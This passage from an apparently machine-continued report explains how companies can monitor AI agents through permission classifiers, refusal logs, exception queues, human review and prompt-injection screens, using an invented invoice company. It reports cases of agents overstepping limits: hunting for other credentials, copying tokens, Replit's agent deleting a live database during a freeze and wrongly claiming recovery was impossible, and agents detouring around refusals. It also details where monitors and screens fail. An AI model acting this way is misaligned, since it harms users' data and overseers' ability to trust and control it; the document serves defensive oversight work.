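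A later experiment on the same tasks suggests that much of the problem is that users' requests leave out limits the agent is expected to follow. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the gates in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The gates approved 54% to 93% of the 143 actions that the answer key prohibited. But 132 of the 143 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention that limit.

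Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying which objects the agent could touch, by owner, environment and project. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Switching to a stronger model without that sentence did not reduce misses for two of the gates. Claude Code's gate improved, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product blocks any action that doesn't get one. When the agents redid the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a company writing its own would leave gaps.

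Clear rules also affect what information a classifier needs. Anthropic found that its classifier rarely needed tool results. In a checking procedure that Yang and colleagues ran with nine models, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were explicit, but did not reduce misses overall when the rules were unstated. The difference was largest when the agent cancelled a job by its number. The models missed 60% of the bad cancellations without earlier results showing who owned the job, and 4% with those results.

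A command to pay invoice 48213 has the same weakness, because the number alone does not show who gets the money. The invented company's gate could look up the supplier and amount in the company's own records, leaving out any free text a supplier had written. Anthropic has since started giving its classifier similar facts, such as whether the destination for a piece of code is public.

Even a well-informed reader can tell little about what some commands will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, first ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the approving model a report of what had changed. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with this method cut the share of tasks ending in harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on one benchmark. On another, where the harmful step was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the share fell from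 62.7% to 6.9%. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the 14.8% and 62.7% figures do not measure Anthropic's own classifier.

A company can work out the effect of a change to its own records before saving it, for example by listing every account number that the change would allow it to pay. It cannot try out a bank transfer and then undo it.

### Refusals as a signal

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead. These limits were still in force in August 2026.

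A single refusal provides little information because refusals are common. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the equivalent gate in Cursor, another programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a business software company, contained a refusal.

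Many refusals have innocent causes. *AC4A* (2026) points out that an agent may ask for more access than it has because the user has not yet granted a permission it needs, or because it is exploring its options. Other refusals are false alarms. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one block. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row in those 200 calls would be only about 1 in 80,000. They probably aren't independent, because an agent that retries a harmless action in a slightly different form will probably be blocked again for the same reason. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent is either stuck or trying to get past the block, and a person should review both cases.

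A longer run is more likely to reach the limit of 20 blocks, even if every call is harmless. At the same false alarm rate, 5,000 harmless checked calls would produce 20 blocks on average. For an agent that works for days, blocks per 1,000 calls would be a fairer measure.

The content of a refused call can matter more than the number of refusals. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, records a run with seven refused requests, one of which carried an administrator's token that the agent had found in a backup file. That request deserved an alarm by itself, but a count would not distinguish it from the other six. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also found in *From Denial to Detour* that agents sometimes bring about a refused result anyway. A log should therefore record the result the agent was seeking, so that someone can check whether it happened later in the run.

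No published study appears to have tested whether refusals predict later harm. Such a study would be difficult because a successful block prevents the harm it might have predicted, and a rule that stops the run leaves no later behavior to study. A company can roughly test this by reviewing 100 runs that contain a refusal and 100 that do not, counting only problems other than the blocked action. If it finds ten problems in the first group and one in the second, refusals are worth following up. If the two groups have similar numbers of problems, that may mean only that the permissions are badly set.

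Published figures on the cost of a refusal log are also lacking, but the largest cost is probably the staff time spent reading it. Claude Code already produces most of the data. *Permission Modes*, an unofficial tutorial, includes output from a sample run that lists each refused call, and *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide, describes an event that fires whenever the classifier refuses one. Suppose the invented company's agent makes 100,000 calls a month and its gates refuse 500. At two kilobytes each, the records would take up one megabyte. Reading them at a minute each would take more than eight hours. The company should also strip passwords and tokens from the entries, because otherwise anyone with access to the log could see them.

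An empty log can mean that the agent tried nothing forbidden or that the rules are not working. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a developer who wrote rules to stop an agent from deleting code branches. The product listed 14 rules as active but never applied them to shell commands, so the agent was still able to delete a branch twice. Yan also reconstructed 30 public incidents, chosen because they were well documented. No one in these incidents reported noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 of them, people noticed only after the damage.

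### Where excess access first became visible

Anthropic reports a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The classifier stopped it because the role did not match the request. The earliest visible sign was the call that named the role, which came before anyone held the new permissions. A simple rule that compared the role's permissions with the read-only request could have caught this.

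It is harder to decide where to monitor for the earlier case, in which an agent looked for other access tokens after a login error. The first clear sign was the search, which came before the agent had used another credential. The error alone was too weak a sign, because logins often fail for harmless reasons. Anthropic's classifier would receive the search command but not the error, because it does not receive tool results. A company can link the two in its own log and set an alarm for when a search for credentials follows a failed login.

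Lim and Neo describe a related case that OpenAI disclosed about its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A user had asked the agent only to keep a job alive, but when the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. A monitor could first have seen the excess access when the agent copied the tokens, and a rule against moving credentials between machines would have prohibited this whatever the agent's reason.

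The best-known case involved no refusal. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds apps from written instructions, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin described the events in public posts as they happened. In a post from 18 July, reproduced by The Stack, he complained that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) describes Lemkin's screenshots of messages in which the agent acknowledged a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

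The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. This agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, although Replit's documentation described a way to roll the database back. The data did come back, according to an account involving Replit's chief executive quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

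A monitor could have caught the agent's misconduct at its first command to alter the live database after the freeze began. The only information the monitor needed was that a freeze was in force. The risk was visible even earlier, because the agent apparently had working access to live data throughout and the freeze was an instruction it could disobey. Anyone who had listed the agent's permissions when the freeze began would have seen that it could still delete everything.

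### The invoice agent's permissions

The invented company can state the scope of each run more easily than a programmer can, because its runs are similar. For each invoice, a program could fill in a statement such as: "This run may release one payment for invoice 48213, to the supplier named on order 7719, of up to €4,200. It may not create or change orders, supplier records or permissions." Both the agent and the gate would receive it. The gate should also enforce the amount and the supplier in ordinary code, so that these limits do not depend on how a model interprets the statement.

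A permission for one payment should work only once. If the bank's system times out, the first payment may have gone through, in which case a retry would pay the supplier twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes reserving a permission before the agent uses it, so that a second agent cannot use it too. After a timeout, the company would keep the reservation in place until someone confirmed whether the first payment went through.

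The agent uses new access only 40 times a month, so a person can approve each use beforehand. At three minutes each, the approvals take two hours a month. Requests that arrive at night should wait, with refusal as the default. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also refuses by default in unattended runs with no permission mode set, denying any call that needs approval unless a rule or other automated check has approved it.

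The most useful alarm would take into account both the block and what the agent does next. Suppose the payment system blocks 300 invoices a month because they have no purchase order. In 290 cases the agent puts the invoice in the exception queue, as it should. In the other ten it tries to create the missing order or log in with another account, and six of those attempts turn out to be misbehaviour. An alarm on every block would have a precision of 2%, compared with 60% for an alarm only on blocks followed by such an attempt. The second alarm would also sound within minutes, while the invoice was still unpaid. The company could also add a hard rule that no run may both create an order and pay against it.

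Monitoring permission requests and blocked actions would not have caught the fraudulent bank change in March. The agent had standing permission to edit bank details, so the change triggered neither a request nor a block. The case of Replit's agent and the live database was similar. The company could withdraw that permission and require the agent to request approval for each of the 200 monthly changes, which would take about ten hours a month to approve.

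Doing the same for every permission would stall the process. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), two AI models chose which permissions each task should have. One model withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, and the other did so in 21%. Even the lower rate would leave 1,100 of the invented company's 10,000 invoices stuck each month. The company should withdraw standing access for actions that are infrequent and expensive to get wrong, and let the agent keep reading invoices and orders freely.

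## Exception queues and human review

Nothing blocked the fraudulent bank change in March, but the agent could still have stopped and asked someone. It does that with about 4% of invoices, sending 20 a day, or 400 a month, to the exception queue. Around 290 of these have no purchase order. The rest might have prices that differ from the order, be possible duplicates, or come from suppliers the agent could not identify.

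A clerk who works through the queue learns which suppliers send bad paperwork and occasionally finds a fraud. The daily count is also useful and takes almost no effort to collect. Cases the agent should have sent to the queue but didn't are the hardest to see, because they are among the 9,600 invoices it handled alone.

### A control chart for the exception rate

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows whether a day's count is unusual. Suppose each of *n* invoices has the same chance *p* of becoming an exception, independently of the others. The count then averages *np*, and the usual limits lie three standard deviations either side:

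*limits = np ± 3 × √(np(1 − p))*

With 500 invoices a day and a 4% exception rate, the average is 20 exceptions, the standard deviation is about 4.4, and the limits are about 7 and 33. Someone should look into any day with six or fewer exceptions, or with 34 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces such a day less than once a year.

A count of 34 exceptions might mean that the purchasing system failed to export its orders. If the count is six, the agent may have started settling doubtful cases by itself, for example by creating missing orders or accepting prices that don't match. The low count is easier to ignore because it looks like a good day, but the suppliers' paperwork is unlikely to have improved overnight.

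The daily chart shows large changes much sooner than small ones. If the agent stopped sending half its exceptions, the count would fall below the lower limit on about one day in eight. If it stopped sending a quarter of them, the chart would take seven months on average to show it. A monthly chart has an average of 400 and limits of about 341 and 459, so it would almost certainly show the drop to 300 at the end of the first month. The company can draw both charts from the same numbers.

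Real exceptions are not independent. One supplier with an expired order might send 40 invoices on the same morning, and all 40 would go to the queue for the same reason. The company can count them as one event, or set the limits from several months of its own daily counts. It should also chart each reason separately, since a rise in one kind of exception can offset a fall in another in the total.

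### Cases the agent does not send

Models differ widely in how readily they pass a case to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each case came with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule had been for similar cases. After making a prediction, the model either acted on it or escalated the case to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and fewer when it was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted accuracy at which it would escalate half its cases was over 100%, so it tended to escalate even when the rule was nearly always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its behaviour, and in 66% of the combinations of model and case type, the model overestimated its own accuracy.

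These are older models, and none was processing invoices. Still, the result suggests that a new model could change the invented company's exception rate even if the invoices stayed the same, so the company should restart its chart whenever it switches models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also derive the point at which an agent should ask. If a review costs less than an error, and the reviewer always gets it right, the agent should pass on any case where its chance of being correct is below:

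*1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)*

If a review costs €10 and a wrong payment costs €1,500, the agent should act without review only when it is at least 99.3% sure. A threshold of 60% would be far too low. Stating the costs in the instructions can help. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and with more reasoning it reached 87%. A small Qwen model improved only when it had both the costs and extra reasoning. The invented company would have to test its own agent, because its errors cost 150 times as much as a review, not four times.

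The queue also needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's confidence. Each day, ordinary code can independently list the invoices that belong in the queue because they have no order, exceed the order amount, or come from a supplier not on file. If the agent paid any of them, that should raise an alarm, whatever the day's queue count. Someone can also read a random sample of the paid invoices to look for cases that code can't recognise. If 1% of the paid invoices should have gone to the queue, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one.

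Some problems never reach the queue because every case looks acceptable by itself. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated companies in which several agents share the work. In one simulation, service agents compensated the same customer in turn, and only requests above an agent's own limit went to finance for review. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the company's cap. In 149 of 240 runs of another simulation, the agents routed a contract away from the reviewer with access to the policy needed to judge it. Ma and colleagues designed the simulations to bring out such failures, so the rates don't show how often they happen in live companies. The failures are still a good reason to apply a review threshold to running totals as well as single cases, and to check who receives each kind of exception.

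### How a full queue delays the alarm

An exception gives early warning only if someone reads it early. Suppose one reviewer clears 12 cases an hour. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the mean time from a case's arrival to the decision on it:

*mean time in hours = 1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour)*

With 9 arrivals an hour, the mean time is 20 minutes. With 11, it is 60 minutes, and more than one case in eight takes over two hours. With 12, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing. Going from 9 to 11 arrivals an hour increases the number of cases by 22% and triples the mean time, although the reviewer works as fast as before.

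The invented company's 20 exceptions a day would not come close to filling this queue. They arrive at 2.5 an hour and take about six minutes each from arrival to decision. The trouble starts when managers give the same reviewer other things to check, though each addition would seem prudent to the manager who made it. The agent's bank-detail changes add ten cases a day and its uses of new access add two, which brings the load to 32 a day, or four an hour. If the reviewer must also read 40 of the agent's 75 daily messages to suppliers, the load reaches nine an hour. Another 16 messages bring it to 11.

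In the model, cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, and most are quick to review while a few take much longer. A single reviewer handles them in order of arrival, without breaks. The 60-minute figure is a long-run average, and a queue this busy takes roughly a week of working hours to settle near it.

A real queue could do better or worse. If every case took exactly five minutes, the mean time at 11 arrivals an hour would be about 33 minutes. Agents also produce cases in bursts, and if a supplier's price increase makes 60 invoices fail at once, the last one waits five hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends calculating the expected delay as the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, which is simpler and needs few of these assumptions. A reviewer who clears 12 cases an hour and has 36 waiting is three hours behind.

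Whether a three-hour wait matters depends on the action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait with the time left to undo the action. If the wait is longer, the company has to add reviewers, send them fewer cases, prohibit that kind of action, or treat silence as a refusal. The company usually has days to reverse a changed bank account, so an hour in the queue does no harm. It may have only minutes to respond to an agent searching for credentials. The company can put alarms about access at the front of the queue. If two came in a day, reviewers would decide each one within about ten minutes, even with 11 cases arriving an hour, and the other cases would barely be delayed.

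### Sorting findings before a person reads them

Companies can also keep the queue short by sorting alarms automatically. The audit experiment by Boston and colleagues tested this with monitors of three scopes. Some checked the documents within a single run. Others compared a run with all the others, for example to see whether the system had extracted unusually little information. One examined the structure of the process by comparing the number of documents the system was supposed to handle with the number it handled.

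Each finding had one of four severity levels, which Boston and colleagues adapted from a US military safety standard:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is unsound | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | A result is materially wrong, or the system missed something important | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result |
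| L3, marginal | The result is worse than it should be but usable | Someone reads a sample from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Little effect | Handle automatically or defer |

The monitors produced 10,453 findings over the experiment's 220 runs. Sorting sent 10,210 of them, all L3, to automatic tracking and left 243 for people to review, a 43-fold reduction.

The reduction is much less impressive than it looks, because 220 of the 243 findings came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden files as documents and so expected 20 documents in each run when there were 10. Because the monitors could not pick out the planted errors, there is no evidence that the remaining 23 findings were the right ones to read. The monitor that raised a finding also determined its level. All findings from one of the cross-run monitors were L2, and all findings from the other were L3. Any company could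 achieve a similar reduction by classifying the findings from its noisiest monitor as unimportant. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this business.

The levels and the three scopes are still useful for organising a queue. At the invented company, a structural check could confirm each evening that every invoice received that day was paid, queued or rejected. If 500 came in and the records account for only 497, three are missing, and neither the payment log nor the queue would show it. Another simple improvement would be to show reviewers a repeated finding once, with a count. The simulator fault produced the same finding in 220 runs, so this would have reduced the 243 findings to 24.

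### How often people catch a dangerous action

Sorting is useless if the reviewer approves everything. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people block dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The auto mode classifier described in the previous section blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

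The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of them. If a person had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check this weak adds little, even if it makes different mistakes from the first.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. Some may have assumed that nothing could really break. A finance clerk who is responsible for the money might do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people instead of tracking individuals as they tire. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones each side would have blocked.

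Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify the new default. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's results the next day, agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. Willison also noted that the classifier lets through 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about prompt injection.

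Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm on a 10-point scale, and "serious" meant at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would give about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The data also came only from accounts that agreed to share it. Users chose their own mode, and people working on sensitive systems may have preferred manual approval, which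 would make it look more dangerous than it is.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, such as booking travel and reading messages. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, over four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

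The most likely reason for the gap is the difference in how common bad actions were. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers encountered one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's session was also short, and each request described the action in plain language. Approval screens in a finance department will usually be closer to Anthropic's test, because most of what an agent proposes is fine.

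For another group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse still, blocking about 20 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve each action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that came back to them. Yan recruited some extra people for this group alone, so the comparison between groups is weaker than it would be with full random assignment.

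In ordinary work, reviewers seem to pay less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The median time before a review arrived also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which is consistent with a growing backlog.

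If reviewers' attention does run out, sending them more cases can make a process less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of decline instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that this can happen. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests that companies look for their own limit by plotting reviewers' errors against their daily load, and keep the load below the point where errors start to rise.

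### Reviewing plans and approving steps

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Of these users, 62% have at some point turned off some or all of the requests by bypassing permission checks or telling the program not to ask again about shell commands.

The figures are not evidence that people review plans 13 times as carefully as single requests. Most single requests are for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind. The 13.6% is stronger evidence that step-by-step approval fails, but there is no matching figure for how often people catch a dangerous plan.

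There are still good reasons to expect more from reviewing a plan. The user sees it once, before the work begins, and knows more than anyone about the goal it concerns. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts developers' oversight into setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Waypoint* (2026), which describes a tool for authorising plans, reports that the experienced developers interviewed rarely watched the agent work. Some treated the plan as a stand-in for the work and assumed the agent had followed it. *Waypoint* also cautions that approving a plan does not show that anyone read it carefully.

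In the March fraud, the plan "Update the supplier's bank details as requested, then pay the invoice due on 12 March" is sensible, but it omits the account number and its source, the two details that make the payment dangerous. The plan also wouldn't show a wrong amount or recipient.

Plan review therefore needs an automated check on each step. At the invented company, the agent could present one plan each morning listing 480 payments, their total, the three that go to accounts changed in the past month, and the 20 invoices left in the queue. A person would approve or amend the plan. Code would then compare every payment with the approved list and stop any that differed. This replaces 480 approval requests with one and draws the reviewer's attention to the three unusual payments.

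### The evidence on the reviewer's screen

The information a reviewer sees can matter as much as the timing of the review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers were each given 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. In one case, a user had asked an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor, who was an approved recipient, a report containing the full invoice rows.

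| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

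Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step only connected facts already shown, with a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Its benefit is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. On cases that depended on several earlier steps, the linked statement did no better than the log. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and reviewers approved nearly a quarter of those even with the best screen.

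Hossain and colleagues recommend that the review screen quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to the event behind it. The facts should come from a trusted record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own description.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a small Microsoft Research study, shows why the source matters. The researchers watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two. In a later test with another 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. With the new display, they were also more confident that the agent was right when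 they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

A tidy summary can reassure a reviewer who should be worried, so the company should judge a review screen by how many bad cases reviewers catch with it rather than by how quickly they finish or how sure they feel.

### What should reach a person

A case should go to a person only if that person can see something a program can't judge and still has time to change the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends asking for human judgement where it changes the decision, and leaving to code the checks that code does faster and more reliably. For example, a request to pay a supplier at a new account should go to a person, who can phone the supplier to confirm the change. An invoice from the same supplier that matches its order,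 its delivery record and an account unchanged for two years should not, however large the payment.

For the invented company, the rules might look like this:

| Case | When a person sees it | Evidence on the screen | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account number for a supplier | Before the number becomes payable | Old and new numbers, the original request and how it arrived, the phone number already on file | The old number stays, and payments to that supplier wait |
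| Use of new access | Before the agent receives it | The task, what the access would allow, any earlier refusal | Refuse |
| Invoice with a missing order or a mismatch | Before payment | Invoice, order, delivery record and the exact difference | Hold it, and alert a manager before the due date |
| Daily payment plan | Before the first release | Total, recently changed accounts, invoices left in the queue | Release only payments to long-standing accounts |
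| Exception count outside its limits | The same day | Counts by reason, recent changes to the model or the rules, a few of the cases | Alert a manager |

The first three rows come to 32 cases a day, or less than three hours' work at five minutes each. That leaves time for the plan, a sample of paid invoices and the occasional burst. Before adding anything to the list, the company should work out the new arrival rate. If it would exceed about nine cases an hour, the company should take something else off the list or hire a second reviewer.

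For a bank-detail change, the reviewer should have to record the number they called and the name of the person who answered. If approval takes only a click, a tired reviewer can approve the change without checking it.

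## Content coming in and messages going out

The fraudster's request in March reached the invented company by email, and any reply from the agent would also have gone out by email. The company can therefore monitor its boundary at two points, where the agent reads content from outside and where it sends messages.

### How a screen marks incoming text

A screen is a monitor, usually a small AI model, that checks each document, email or web page for instructions aimed at the agent before the agent reads it. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic screens whatever the agent's tools return, including files, web pages and the output of other programs. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the screen still passes the content on, but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

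*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists three possible responses: block the content, pass it on with a flag, or neutralise it by marking it as quoted material. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. A blocked invoice may go unpaid until the supplier asks about it, while an unnecessary flag does no harm if the agent still processes the invoice correctly.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A request to bring a laptop to a workshop is an instruction, but it is not an injection because it is meant for a person. Invoices contain many similar lines, such as "Please quote this number with your payment", so a screen that reacts to any instruction would flag most of them.

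Kale and Vishwanath found this problem in probes, which are screens that need very little computation because they reuse the agent model's internal calculations. At their default setting, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 90% of harmless instructions addressed to people. Adding harmless examples that closely resembled the attacks to the training data reduced this to 33%. Probes usually pass what they flag to a slower second check. If 1% of the content carried an attack, the standard probes would send 315,000 of every million items to that check, and the retrained ones 74,000. At one second per item, the check would take 88 hours for the standard probes and 21 for the retrained ones. These figures come from simulated applications that the probes had seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low but the catch rate varied by model.

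A screen of this kind would probably pass the March email, which was a plain fraud with no hidden instruction in it.

Filtering more aggressively would not help much. *ActGuard* (2026) points out that outside content can mix legitimate guidance with malicious instructions, so heavy filtering also removes information the agent needs. It proposes checking each action just before the agent takes it, and searching the content for a cause only if the action is unexpected.

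### Choosing a screen

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 screens on the tool outputs of two simulated agent benchmarks. False alarm rates on harmless outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. One screen gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score.

False alarms add up because an agent reads several things per task. On one benchmark, a screen that flagged 30% of harmless outputs would have stopped 69% of tasks. If the invented company's agent reads four outside texts per invoice and its screen blocks 1% of harmless texts, the screen would hold up about 394 good invoices a month, assuming the errors are independent. That is almost as many as the exception queue receives now.

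Screens caught more injections when the content resembled their training data. With each threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, one screen trained on material from a popular test of emails, tables and code caught 95% of the injections in that test, but only 2% in one of the agent benchmarks. The screen that did best on the agent benchmarks, catching 82% and 100%, was trained on text that looks like tool output. Every screen missed most injections of at least one kind. Liu used a fixed set of published attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular screen would get past it more often.

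False alarm rates were more predictable than catch rates. Screens that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, although false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict those on the benchmarks. A company can therefore compare candidate screens by running a month of its own harmless invoices through each and counting the flags. It should also check the settings, because labeling text as tool output cut one screen's false alarms on one benchmark from 86% to 4%.

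### What the July 2026 evaluation measured

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how well agents resist injections with and without safeguards. The testers used the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. They ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic published these success rates:

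| Models | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The measured gain for Anthropic's models is tiny because almost no attacks succeeded even without the safeguards. An average success rate of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 tries, assuming 720 tries against each of three models. If the safeguards did nothing, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the tests without them.

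Zero successes in 720 tries against one model also does not prove that there is no risk. If all the tries were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten tries at each scenario probably tend to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

Auto mode combines the screen on incoming content with the classifier that checks actions, so the evaluation cannot show how much the screen contributed. The larger gain for OpenAI's model came from Auto-review, a permission gate, and OpenAI has since released a new version of it. The testers supplied their own browser tools, which left out the protections in each developer's browser extension. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model that was not in the test.

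The results still help a company decide how much protection it needs. Suppose ten of the invented company's invoices each month carried an attack like those in the test. A model that followed 0.09% of these attacks would do so about once in nine years, while one that followed 19% would do so about twice a month. A company that runs an older or cheaper model has more reason to pay for a screen, and it should test the model it uses.

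### Checks on an outgoing message

Harmless content can become a leak depending on where it is sent. In an incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt. By default, the classifier trusts only the code project the agent is working in.

Facts about the destination seem to improve such checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code project was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

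The invented company could check five things in each message to a supplier:

| What to check | Cheap rule | What needs a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Is the address in the supplier file? | A person decides whether a new address is genuine |
| Public or private destination | Is the destination on the approved list? | A person approves any public post |
| Attachment | Does the file belong to this supplier and this invoice? | A model checks whether the contents match the request |
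| Sensitivity of the data | Does the text contain account numbers, passwords or tax numbers? | A model looks for confidential facts in ordinary sentences |
| Promises | Does the text mention a discount, a refund or a new payment date? | A model compares the promise with written policy, and a person approves exceptions |

The rules in the middle column cost almost nothing per message, so the company can apply them to all 1,500 messages a month. No single rule is enough, though. In the example from Hossain and colleagues' study, the agent mistakenly attached full invoice rows instead of totals, and a rule on recipients would have let the message through because the auditor was an approved recipient. A rule on attachments might have caught the mistake, but only if it could look up what the user had asked the agent to send.

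Promises are the hardest of the five to check with rules. "We will pay you on Friday" may be routine or may commit the company to paying a disputed invoice early, depending on the purchase order and the state of the dispute. A model with access to those records can classify most promises correctly. It should refer any promise the records don't support to a person.

### Results posted in public

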